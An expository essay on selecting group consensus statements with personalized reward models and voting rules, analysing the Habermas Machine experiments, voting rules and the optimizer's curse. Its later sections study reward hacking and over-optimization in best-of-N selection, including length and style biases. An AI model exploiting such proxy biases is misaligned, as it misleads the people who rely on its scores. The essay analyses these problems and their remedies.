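Three judges rank six texts from best to worst as a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and two rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. All five prefer c′ to c, but the two groups disagree about every other pair.

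Training on all the judges' comparisons gives feature 1 a weight of about 0.22 and feature 2 a weight of about 0.09. The weight on feature 1 is positive because the majority prefers a to b and b to c, and feature 1 decreases from a to b to c. Compared with c, c′ has 0.1 less of feature 1, which lowers its score by 0.022 points, and 0.05 more of feature 2, which raises it by less than 0.005. The model therefore scores c′ below c, even though all five judges prefer c′.

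The model could rank c′ above c, as everyone prefers, by giving feature 2 more than twice the weight of feature 1. But those weights would fit the many comparisons between the a, b and c groups less well, and because c and c′ are so similar, getting their order wrong hardly changes the loss. Ge and colleagues show that the same failure can occur with a wide range of loss functions, including the standard one. They also design a rule that never goes against a unanimous preference. It ranks texts by the number of majority contests each one wins, as far as a weighted sum of the features can produce that order.

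These worst-case results do not show how often real reward models ignore a unanimous preference. Real models can also adjust their features during training, as Bakker and colleagues' model did, which gives them more freedom than the proof allows.

Combining separate predictions avoids this failure at the group stage. If every member's predicted score is higher for c′ than for c, the mean, the Schulze rule and the minimum rule will all rank c′ higher. In other cases, the minimum rule can fail to reflect a preference that most members share. In the group of five, it ties A and C because the fifth member scores both at 2. The predictions themselves can still be wrong, since a personalized model also has limited flexibility and may score c above c′ for everyone.

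*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defends ordinary training on the grounds that developers usually collect only one judgement on each pair of answers, so the data contain no split votes. If one answer beats every other in the data, the reward model gives it the highest score. When several people judge each pair, developers can get the same guarantee by replacing the votes with the majority's choice. The model then ranks answers by how many pairwise comparisons they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the group of five, C wins two comparisons, A one and B none.

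The guarantee for single judgements covers only the recorded choices, not the group's opinions. Suppose the fourth member happens to judge A against C, and the first member judges the other two pairs. The records then show A beating both B and C, so the model ranks A first, although a majority of the group prefers C. If the records instead contain the majority's verdict, the model identifies the group's Condorcet winner, but it applies the same verdict to every later group, including groups where most members share the fourth member's view.

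### A jury of personalized reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* keeps the votes separate when choosing ordinary chatbot answers as well as group statements. Each juror is a personalized LoRe reward model. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user receives. Anyone can inspect the jurors' rankings and see how the rule turned them into a decision, which is impossible with a pooled score. The system periodically adds new people to the pool of jurors to keep up with changing values.

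The main voting rule is instant runoff. It counts first choices, eliminates the candidate with the fewest and transfers those votes to each juror's next choice, until one candidate has a majority. Like the Schulze rule, it protects against clones, because when one copy is eliminated, its votes pass to the other. Unlike the Schulze rule, it does not always elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate that beats every rival one to one. If that candidate is a compromise that few jurors rank first, it can be eliminated early.

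A small simulation shows how much the choice of voting rule can matter. Its invented jurors come from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries and give different weights to care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The system estimated each juror's weights from comparisons, and the estimated models ordered 86% to 91% of pairs the same way as the true models. Juries of 30 then voted on ten answers to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The simulation repeated each vote with 200 randomly drawn juries and compared instant runoff with plurality (which counts only first choices), Borda and Copeland.

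When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven cases out of nine. When juries mixed the centuries, this happened on one question out of three. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff most often chose the answer that the sixteenth-century juries favoured, while Borda and Copeland most often chose the twentieth-century juries' favourite. A likely reason is that plurality and instant runoff depend heavily on first choices, which helps an answer with a block of supporters, while Borda and Copeland use every comparison, which helps an answer that many jurors find acceptable.

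The simulation is too small to show which rule is best, and its jurors' values are its designer's guesses about history. But it suggests that the rule matters most when the members disagree, which is when a group most needs help finding a statement. The person who sets up such a system has considerable power over the result, even if all the predictions are accurate.

### Choosing several statements

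When a disagreement has no good compromise, a group may be better served by a short list of statements that covers its main positions. *Generative Social Choice* takes this approach. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* notes that the approach gives minorities a guarantee without requiring any one statement to satisfy everyone.

The method divides the group into roughly equal parts, one for each statement on the list. It first looks for the statement that some part of the group would like most, judged by the lowest score anyone in that part gives it. It assigns the statement to those supporters, sets them aside and repeats with everyone else. The aim is that no part large enough to deserve its own statement can find one that every member rates higher than any member rates the statement they were assigned.

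Suppose the group of five wants two statements, one for three members and one for two. The third-highest score is 6 for A, 5 for B and 7 for C, so the method chooses C and assigns it to the first three members. The lower of the other two members' scores is 2 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so the method adds B. The five members score their assigned statements 7, 7, 7, 5 and 4. No single candidate scores as well with every member, but the group does not get one text that all its members can sign.

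The method compares scores between people, so arbitrary constants are again a problem. Adding 4 to the fifth member's scores would replace B with A on the list, even though the fifth member prefers B to the other two statements. A list based on labelled ratings, as in *Generative Social Choice*, is less vulnerable to this problem than one based on scores from a reward model trained on pairs.

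## What groups said about the outputs chosen for them

The most direct way to test ranking is to show a group statements from the same language model with and without ranking, and ask the members how much they agree with each. Bakker and colleagues did this with 530 people in groups of five. The questions were new, but the models had trained on others about the same topics. For each question, the members rated two statements from each of four versions of the system. The full version chose the best of sixteen candidates by average predicted approval. A second version used the same fine-tuned language model but wrote only one candidate, so there was no ranking. The other two used the original Chinchilla with only a written prompt, one with three worked examples and one with none.

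### The gain from ranking alone

Participants agreed slightly more with the ranked statements. In a regression that allows for generous raters and easy questions, ranking raised the log-odds of a rating above any given point by 0.12 (p = 0.011), which multiplies the odds by 1.13. If half the ratings of unranked statements were "agree" or better, about 53% of the ratings of ranked ones would be (margin of error 51% to 55%). Fine-tuning the language model on well-written statements had a larger effect, raising the log-odds by 0.40 compared with prompting the model with examples, enough to raise 50% to 60%.

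For a group that wants a joint statement, average agreement may matter less than whether anyone refuses to sign. Before writing their opinions, participants rated a blunt position statement such as "The government should increase taxes on the rich". Bakker and colleagues called a question divisive for a group if some members agreed with this statement and others disagreed. This happened 50.6% of the time, and the table covers only these questions. The middle column gives the share of statements that divided the group less than the position statement did. The last column gives the share of questions on which a version produced a statement that every member supported.

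| Version | Less divisive than the position statement | Unanimous support |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, no ranking | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Original model, prompted with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Original model, prompted without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

Fine-tuning made no visible difference to unanimity, while ranking raised it by nine percentage points. This makes sense because only the reward model, which did the ranking, had learned from agreement ratings. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 35% to 46% with ranking and 27% to 37% without. The same groups rated both versions, so the overlap does not rule out a real difference. But the width of the intervals suggests there were only about 300 divisive questions, so ranking would have made the difference on fewer than thirty. The measure leaves out neutral ratings, so a statement with four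 supporters and one undecided member can apparently count as unanimous.

On 59% of the divisive questions, even the full system produced no statement that everyone supported. One example is the smoking round from the section on training, where the full system produced the statement about banning smoking in public places and the version without ranking produced the one about homes with children. Every member preferred the full system's statement, but Participant 3, who wanted a ban in the home, still disagreed with it.

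Bakker and colleagues repeated the test with 267 people in groups of four, on topics kept out of the training data. The effect of ranking was 0.26 (p = 0.0002), which would raise 50% to about 56%. This shows that the reward model can help on unfamiliar topics, but not that ranking works better on them, since the difference between 0.26 and the earlier 0.12 could be chance. These groups also had less to disagree about, since only 37% of their questions were divisive.

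The reason people preferred the ranked statements is less clear. Participants also rated more of them "excellent quality", so the reward model may partly have picked statements that read better to everyone. Bakker and colleagues could have settled this with a fifth version that ranked the same candidates using a pooled reward model, but they did not include one.

### People whose opinions the system left out

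The researchers tested whether the statements suited the particular group by secretly leaving some members' opinions out of the system's input. Those members agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the others did, but their quality ratings barely differed.

The contrast between agreement and quality is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). It also eases the researchers' concern that people might use the quality rating to express agreement. If everyone did that, the left-out members' quality ratings would have fallen along with their agreement.

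The half-point difference may understate how much a person's opinion matters. Members whose opinions were left out often agreed with someone whose opinion the system did use, and a statement that suited one would usually suit both. A lone dissenter probably loses more from being left out, but the researchers do not report the difference separately for dissenters.

Researchers could calculate the same difference for the version without ranking to find out how much of the 0.47 comes from ranking and how much from the language model. They could also let the language model read all five opinions but leave one member's predicted approval out of the ranking. The drop in that member's agreement would measure the effect of including their predicted approval.

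### Three rules and no reliable difference

To test whether the choice of combining rule matters, Bakker and colleagues gave groups statements chosen by the mean, the product or the minimum of the predicted approvals. They then combined the members' real ratings in the same three ways. If the rules worked as intended, the statements chosen by each rule would score highest when the real ratings were combined by that rule. For example, the statements chosen by the minimum would have the highest minimum real rating.

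Only one comparison between the rules was clearly distinguishable from chance, and it went the wrong way. Statements chosen by their mean predicted rating had a higher minimum real rating than statements chosen by their minimum predicted rating. The researchers think that choosing by the mean already raises the lowest rating in a group, so the other rules add little. In the smoking round, for example, the statement about public places had the highest mean and product of real ratings among the four statements and tied for the highest minimum, so all three rules could choose it even though the group included an open dissenter.

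The rules may have selected similar texts because the candidates all contained much the same compromise.

Weak predictions could have the same effect. The minimum depends on a single member's score, and prediction errors can easily change which member that is. Suppose all five members would rate a candidate 5, and each prediction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The predicted mean will usually be within half a point of 5. The predicted minimum will average about 3.8, and it will differ between equally good candidates because of the error in a single prediction. Choosing by the minimum would then mostly avoid the candidate with the worst underestimate, which might explain why the mean did better even for the least satisfied member. The arbitrary constants that pairwise training can leave in each person's scores would make this worse.

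The groups may also have disagreed too little. On about half the questions in the main evaluation, all the members started on the same side, so a statement that suited one of them probably suited the rest. The simulation with jurors from three centuries fits this explanation, since the voting rule mattered mostly when juries included people from different centuries.

Bakker and colleagues could check part of this without recruiting anyone, by counting how often the three rules picked different candidates from the saved predictions. If the rules usually picked the same candidate, the experiment had little chance of finding a difference between them. To separate the explanations, researchers would need the members to rate all sixteen candidates, and could then apply the three rules to the real ratings as well as to the predictions. This would take no more ratings than the main evaluation, in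 which participants judged eight statements twice, but it would leave no second ratings for the consistency check.

| Winners when the rules use real ratings | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same candidate under every rule, even on divisive questions | The candidates are too similar |
| Different candidates on divisive questions, the same one on the rest | The groups had too little conflict |
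| Different candidates on many questions, but the predictions do not identify them | The predictions are too weak |

The explanations can all be partly true, and each calls for a different remedy. Ranking needs candidates that differ in content and a reward model that can predict which members each one suits, so improving one would not help if the other were missing.

### Ranking in later systems

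Ranking seems to have contributed more in the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues ran three sets of sessions, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, partly to measure what each component of the system added. They write in their 2026 paper that the simulated election (the reward model together with the voting rule) contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. They do not say how large the effect was, and the main text of their 2024 paper leaves the detailed results to its supplement.

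This reverses the order in the 2022 ratings, where fine-tuning added more than three times as much as ranking. The newer reward model may have chosen better because it learned from more people's rankings and used an election that arbitrary constants could not affect.

The forum explainer *habermas machine* describes one session from the supplement, on whether voting should be compulsory. The group chose among statements from the full system, the fine-tuned model without an election, the original model with an election, and the original model alone. In the first round, the members picked the full system's statement. It was mainly against compulsory voting and proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion, an idea no participant had mentioned. After writing critiques, the members picked a revised statement from the fine-tuned model without an election, but the revised statements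 were all very similar. By the end, four of the five members agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and the fifth still dissented.

De and colleagues isolated the effect of ranking more cleanly in their work on fact-checking notes for X. Twenty people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared the notes that the simulated jury had scored highest with randomly chosen candidates for the same posts, without knowing which was which. The raters found the top-scoring note more helpful 61.5% of the time (57% to 66%). Part of the advantage came from picking a candidate that drew on better source notes. When both candidates drew on the same source notes, the figure was 59.1% (50% to 68%), and that interval just reaches chance. The top-scoring notes had also passed checks for neutral wording, length and working links, which the random candidates apparently had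 not, so the checks may account for a little of the gain.

In a larger experiment, 42 participants preferred the system's note to the best human-written note on the same post 75.2% of the time. De and colleagues included only posts for which their own scoring model rated the new note above the existing ones and above X's threshold for display, so the figure covers only posts where the system was predicted to do well. The simulated jury in both experiments consisted of past raters on X. The results therefore show that a jury's predicted approval can identify notes that other people find helpful, but they don't test how well the system predicts the participants' own judgments.

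*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a group statement, more than any of these experiments did, but used language models as judges instead of people.

### Comparisons with human writers

Groups preferred the complete systems to simpler alternatives by wider margins than the ranking step alone would suggest. In Bakker and colleagues' main evaluation, groups preferred the full system's statements to those of the prompted models more than 70% of the time, excluding ties. In the follow-up experiment on model size, the same system beat the two prompted versions 80% and 82% of the time.

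The researchers also asked members of groups of four to rate three statements from the full system and the anonymous opinions the other three members had written. On average, they agreed more with the statements than with the opinions 78% of the time. They rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time. On unfamiliar topics the figures were 76% and 59.5%.

These wins are less impressive than they look, because participants had followed instructions to give and justify their own views and had not written the opinions as compromises. A fairer comparison would be with a statement by someone who had read all the opinions and was trying to write something the group would accept.

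Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators. They recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators were ordinary participants from a crowd-sourcing platform, not professionals. The researchers trained them to write group statements, although the forum explainer wrongly calls them untrained, and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine.

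The members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also agreed with it more strongly and rated its quality higher. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected people's judgements, but the members still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length. A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel found no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

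The system's lead of 56% to 44% was over briefly trained amateurs, so it is weak evidence of how the system would do against an experienced mediator. Real mediators can also ask questions and revise their drafts, whereas these amateurs could not respond to critiques. However, the amateurs needed several minutes to write each statement, and the system needed seconds.

This comparison is a cleaner test of predicted approval than the main sessions, because the machine supplied only one statement per round. In the main sessions, members voted on four of its statements, so some of the support for the winning statements reflects the members' own choice.

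After members of the main sessions criticised the winning statement, they preferred the winning revision to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked the revision only because they had put more work into it. To check, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 245 people and showed them new statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had been given their critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher. A critique gives the system information that the first opinion may lack, because the person is reacting to an actual compromise, and both the language model and the reward model can use it.

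### The weight of minority opinions

To find out whose opinions the group statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns text into a list of numbers. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for "yes" and "no" and calculated where each opinion and group statement fell on it. They then estimated how much weight each side's opinions needed to reproduce the statement's position.

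Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the estimated weight of their opinions was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinions all lay at +1 and the minority's at −1, that change would move the statement from 0.42 (0.71 − 0.29) to 0.28 (0.64 − 0.36). Tessler and colleagues suspect that the first statement appeals to the majority and so draws critiques from the minority, and that the system then takes those critiques into account.

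The program's measure of position is rough. Its scores for people's written opinions correlated at 0.64 with their ratings of the position statement, accounting for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. The weights are also averages, so statements could give the minority its proportional share in most groups and almost none in a few. They measure what a statement says, not how the minority felt about it.

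Participants' own views moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority. The majority grew on 29% to 32% of questions, and the minority on 20% to 26%, between the ratings of the position statement given before and after the discussion. Groups also became less divided. In the first set of sessions, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge in this way, but in an exploratory analysis, groups that had preferred the human mediator's statement did. The convergence may therefore come from mediation in general rather than from the machine in particular.

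### Tests with representative samples

To see whether their results held beyond crowd-sourcing platforms, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies. It selected a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, and every small group discussed the same nine questions.

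Support for the group statements was about as high as in the earlier sessions. Participants again preferred the revised statements to the first ones, and the groups again became less divided. Opinion across the whole assembly also moved in one direction on five of the nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK, while views on Brexit did not change.

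The assembly followed the same procedure as the main sessions, so its members again cast the deciding votes. Its results confirm that a representative group will endorse what the whole process produces, but it did not repeat the comparison with human mediators. It also left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of a normal citizens' assembly, which might have given people firmer views and made them less willing to accept a compromise.

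For *Generative Social Choice*, researchers derived five statements on abortion policy from one survey, then asked a new sample of 100 US residents how well the statements captured their views. They matched each statement to a bloc of 20 participants. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one gave a rating below "well", the midpoint of the scale.

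These people had not contributed to the statements, so the result suggests that the list represented a wider public than those who had supplied the opinions. The result cannot be compared with those for single statements, because the matching gave people on opposite sides different texts.

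## How choosing the top-scoring candidate magnifies prediction errors

A reward model overrates some candidates and underrates others, and a candidate is more likely to score highest if the model has overrated it. A model that is right on average across all the candidates therefore predicts too high a score, on average, for the one it picks. This may partly explain why ranking raised agreement only slightly in Bakker and colleagues' main evaluation.

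### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose three candidates each have a true appeal of 0, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved more generally that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

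In practice, candidates also differ in true appeal. Suppose true appeal has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the real differences are as large as the errors. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. The highest of sixteen draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's predicted appeal averages 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. Only half of the variance in the predictions comes from real differences, so the winner's true appeal averages half its predicted appeal, or 1.25.

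Ranking still helps a lot, because a randomly chosen candidate would average 0 and even a perfect predictor's choice would average only 1.77. But the winner's predicted appeal is a poor estimate of how the group will respond. A developer who knew the size of the errors could correct this estimate by halving it, which wouldn't change the winner. The table shows how the figures change with the number of candidates.

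| Candidates | Winner's predicted appeal | Winner's true appeal | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Going from sixteen candidates to a hundred takes about six times as much computation. It raises the top-scoring candidate's predicted appeal by one point and its true appeal by half a point.

The predictor in this example orders 75% of pairs correctly. If its accuracy were 62%, which is typical for newcomers in PRISM, the true appeal of the top-scoring of sixteen candidates would average 0.65. At 87%, GPT-4o's accuracy on abortion, it would average 1.62. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to some of their paper's figures, confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values become more spread out. The candidates for one group probably have similar true values, which makes the disappointment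 larger.

### Errors that cancel in a group and errors that do not

Averaging the predictions for a group of five cancels some of the errors. Suppose the candidates' true average appeal to the group has a standard deviation of 1, and so does the error in each member's prediction. If the five errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45. The top-scoring candidate's predicted appeal then averages 1.93, while its true appeal averages 1.61.

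But a single reward model makes all five predictions for the same candidate. If it overrates long or polished text, it will do so for every member, and averaging the predictions won't reduce that error. The table compares these cases with a mixed case, in which half of the variance in each member's error is common to all five.

| Errors in the five predictions | Winner's predicted appeal | Winner's true appeal |
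|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Independent | 1.93 | 1.61 |
| Half shared | 2.23 | 1.40 |
| Entirely shared | 2.50 | 1.25 |

Adding members would help little in the mixed case. Even with thousands of members, the winner's true appeal would average only 1.44, because the shared half of the error would remain.

A simulated election has the same weakness. Rankings remove the arbitrary constants in each person's scores, but the reward model's bias toward long text moves the same candidate up all five predicted ballots. That candidate may then win unanimously, which makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

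Independent errors do more harm under the minimum rule than under the mean, because the minimum rule scores each candidate by its lowest prediction alone. If all five members would like any given candidate equally, the lowest of the five prediction errors varies more from candidate to candidate (a standard deviation of 0.67) than the average error (0.45). The minimum rule's winner has an average true appeal of about 1.5, compared with 1.61 for the mean rule's winner. The predicted minimum for the minimum rule's winner averages a little under 1, which underestimates its true appeal.

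### Length and style

Reward models pick up features that tend to accompany good text without making it good. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that reward models favour certain kinds of formatting and other surface patterns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a bias towards length as a commonly reported problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It found that smaller models relied more heavily on length, and that correcting for length during training did not solve the wider problem of overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The Habermas Machine's reward model is also small, but it was trained differently, so these findings are only suggestive of how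 it behaves.

Length also affected people's own judgements in Tessler and colleagues' comparison with human mediators, so it becomes a source of error when it raises predicted approval more than real approval. Suppose the sixteen candidates average 100 words with a standard deviation of 20, and every 20 extra words add half a point to each member's predicted approval but nothing to their real approval. Even if the model made no other mistakes, the winner would average 116 words, and its true appeal would be 1.58 instead of the 1.77 expected without this bias. Developers can look for the bias by comparing the lengths of winners and other candidates, but they would still need human ratings to know whether people wanted the extra words.

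Style may cause more trouble when one language model both writes and judges. Zhang and colleagues found that the models that mentioned facts about the user most often in their own answers also gave such mentions the most credit when judging, although human judges hardly cared about them. The rank correlation was 0.90, but this figure is rough because it comes from only five models. If the pattern also holds for group statements, a system that uses the same model to write and rank them will overrate statements that share the model's habits in its predictions for every member.

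### When pushing harder lowers real approval

In the calculations so far, generating more candidates always raises true appeal, though by less than predicted. Over-optimization is more serious because, past a certain point, further effort to raise the predicted score lowers real approval.

The best-known early measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a large, fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs had moved from those of the original language model, and then fell. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak the "hacking threshold".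 They compare best-of-N to an auction, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that independent errors following a bell curve never make actual approval fall as N grows. The effect of a larger N depends on the predictor's errors among the texts it scores highest, because best-of-N selects from those. With 16 candidates, half of all winners come from the highest-scoring 4% of texts the language model could write, and with 64 they come from the top 1%. If the highest scores go mostly to texts whose approval the predictor badly overestimates, a larger N selects such texts more often. This happens when the errors are occasionally enormous. It can also happen with bell-curve errors if they are larger for bad texts than for good ones.

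Suppose good statements have a true appeal of 1 and bad statements have a true appeal of 0, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for good statements and 2 for bad ones. Given one of each, the model scores the good statement higher 69% of the time. Given eight of each, it ranks a good statement first only 18% of the time, compared with 50% for picking at random. This happens because at least one of the eight bad statements usually gets a score that is far too high. For a group, the bad statements might be ones that take a position rarely seen in the training data, so the reward model has little basis for scoring them.

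In recent tests, such failures occurred but were far from universal. Gui and colleagues tested 65 pairings of a task and a reward model, with 32 candidates per question. In six pairings, all involving coding, the top eighth of the ranking contained a smaller share of correct answers than the candidates as a whole. One of these reward models did best with N = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by N = 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start, by a total of 7.6 to 17.1 points. In Yu and colleagues' tests, best-of-N accuracy reached 79.3% on school mathematics problems, then dropped to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

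A group system that chooses among sixteen candidates applies much less selection pressure than one choosing among 512, and the Habermas Machine's reward model learned from the kind of statements it ranks. But the researchers could see the decline in these tests because the problems had correct answers. Group statements have no answer key, so researchers could detect a similar decline only from the members' ratings.

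How far one can safely optimize against a reward model also depends on how much preference data it has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a model with 70 billion parameters. They found that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Optimizing beyond what the data can support risks over-optimization. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the maximum gain by only a little more than a tenth, or by more if what the model learns from one question generalizes poorly to others. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing against a reward model resembles choosing among random draws from a bell curve with noisy feedback, much like the calculation with sixteen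 candidates.

### When the language model changes

A reward model learns from texts that a particular language model wrote. If developers later replace that language model or train it further, the reward model has to score unfamiliar texts, a form of distribution shift. Wolf and colleagues explain that training a language model against a reward model is enough to cause this shift, because the outputs drift away from the ones that people compared. Reranking doesn't change the language model, but choosing from more candidates selects less typical texts.

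Even the format of the reward model's input can affect whether accuracy falls as N grows. Gui and colleagues gave one reward model the same answers to mathematics problems in two layouts, one with the question and one without. With the question, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and then hardly changed. Without it, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell 6 points by N = 256. When they hid the question but kept the original layout, they found no reliable fall, so the new layout was probably part of the cause.

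This is a practical concern for the group method because language models improve quickly, and a group would want the newest one to write its statements. Even if a newer model writes better candidates, the group may end up with a worse statement if the old reward model misjudges the newer model's style.

### A test with up to fifty candidates

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) tested whether a version of the Habermas Machine improves when it has more candidates to choose from. They built it from DeepMind's published code, but replaced the specially trained models with prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a general language model. They took the questions and opinions from the Habermas Machine's data.

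The study represents each member by a language model prompted with the member's opinion and an instruction to write in agreement with it. The researchers measured how well this model predicted each candidate statement, token by token, using a metric called perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting each token was, on average, about as hard as guessing among eight equally likely options. A statement's score is its highest perplexity for any member, and lower is better.

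The comparison method was plain best-of-N, which picks the candidate with the lowest score on this measure. The researchers calculated the scores once with Gemma and once with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Candidates | Habermas version (Gemma) | Best-of-N (Gemma) | Habermas version (Llama) | Best-of-N (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 18.6 | 12.2 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 15.6 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 7.6 |

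Best-of-N improved and the Habermas version did not, but the comparison favored best-of-N because it chose its statements by the same measure the researchers used to grade them. Best-of-N also improved when scored with Llama, but that check is only partly independent because Llama's scores are also perplexities from a very similar prompt. The Habermas version chooses by a simulated election, so its statements could become more acceptable to people without becoming easier to predict.

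Perplexity is also a doubtful stand-in for approval. Blair and Larson compared it with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. The match improved as the model read more of each person's opinion, but Blair and Larson describe it as "still somewhat low" even when the model read the whole opinion.

They also asked GPT-4.1 to rank the statements from six methods on behalf of each member. The worst rank any member gave averaged 3.33 for best-of-50, 5.33 for best-of-5, and 5.40 for the Habermas version with five candidates. GPT-4.1 did not compare Habermas versions with different numbers of candidates, so this test does not show whether more candidates would help. No people rated the outputs in any of these comparisons.

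The scores may have stayed flat because Gemma's predicted rankings had little to do with the measure. If a predictor contains no information about the quality that matters, picking from fifty candidates is no better than picking from one. Over-optimization doesn't explain the flat scores, because it would have made them worse as candidates were added. The trained reward model might have done better, since it ranked statements more accurately than a prompted general model in Tessler and colleagues' own test.

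### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same candidates. The system can average their scores or take the lowest. If the models' errors are independent, averaging five models raises the winner's true appeal from 1.25 to 1.61, the same gain as from five members in the earlier calculation. But models trained on the same ratings will share many biases, including any toward longer outputs, and averaging cannot remove those.

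Gui and colleagues note that ensembles of reward models can reduce over-optimization in some settings, but Wolf and colleagues describe the improvements from earlier ensembles as limited. The extra computation would be manageable for a group system, since five reward models the size of the Habermas Machine's would together have a tenth as many parameters as the single reward model Bakker and colleagues used.

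### Penalties for unfamiliar text

Another remedy is to lower a candidate's score when the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. Yu and colleagues train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal state when it processes typical answers. The network predicts poorly for unusual answers, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. Suppose one candidate scores 2.5 with an unfamiliarity of 1.0, and another scores 2.2 with an unfamiliarity of 0.2. If the multiple is 0.5, the adjusted scores are 2.0 and 2.1, so the system chooses the second candidate.

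On the school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. On the harder reasoning tasks, which were unlike the second network's training data, it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but the same method reached 18.5% with fewer candidates.

A penalty for unfamiliar text might disadvantage the group, because it would tend to favour bland statements and could remove ones that introduce new ideas. In the Habermas Machine session on compulsory voting, for example, the winning statement contained an idea that no participant had mentioned.

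### Softer selection and smaller N

Instead of always returning the top candidate, a system can pick one at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. Khalaf and colleagues found that this avoids the fall in quality if developers tune the amount of randomness, which requires some true ratings. Gui and colleagues found that limiting the number of candidates, N, separately for each task and reward model worked about as well. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the limit raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average, and by 9.2 points in the six pairs of task and reward model where the top of the ranking was unreliable. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only a modest benefit from selecting less strictly by score in models that control robots. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time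 Alignment* (2026) offers a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates the problem but may be too conservative in practice.

A random draw is also harder to defend to a group than to a chatbot user, because members could reasonably object that a second run on the same opinions might have given them a different statement by chance. Limiting N avoids this objection, but with only sixteen candidates, lowering it may help little.

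### Fresh ratings after each change

Collecting new ratings whenever the language model changes addresses distribution shift directly. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds, each time collecting comparisons of the newest outputs, retraining the reward model and training the language model against it. Over-optimization shrank with each round, though the gains levelled off after about three. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds together gave the best results. A little over-optimization remained after four rounds in every setup they tried. The models were small, and a larger reward model stood in for human judges, so the number of rounds needed may differ for real groups.

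Bakker and colleagues gained little from their second round of ratings. A new language model would be a stronger reason to pay for another round.

### Letting the group vote on a shortlist

The members' vote on the Habermas Machine's four shortlisted statements also corrects some of the reward model's errors. In the single-predictor example, each of the four is the predicted best of sixteen candidates and has an average true appeal of 1.25. If the members reliably choose the best of the four, the winner's true appeal will average about 2.1. If the reward model alone picked from the same 64 candidates, its choice would have a predicted appeal of 3.31 but a true appeal of only 1.66.

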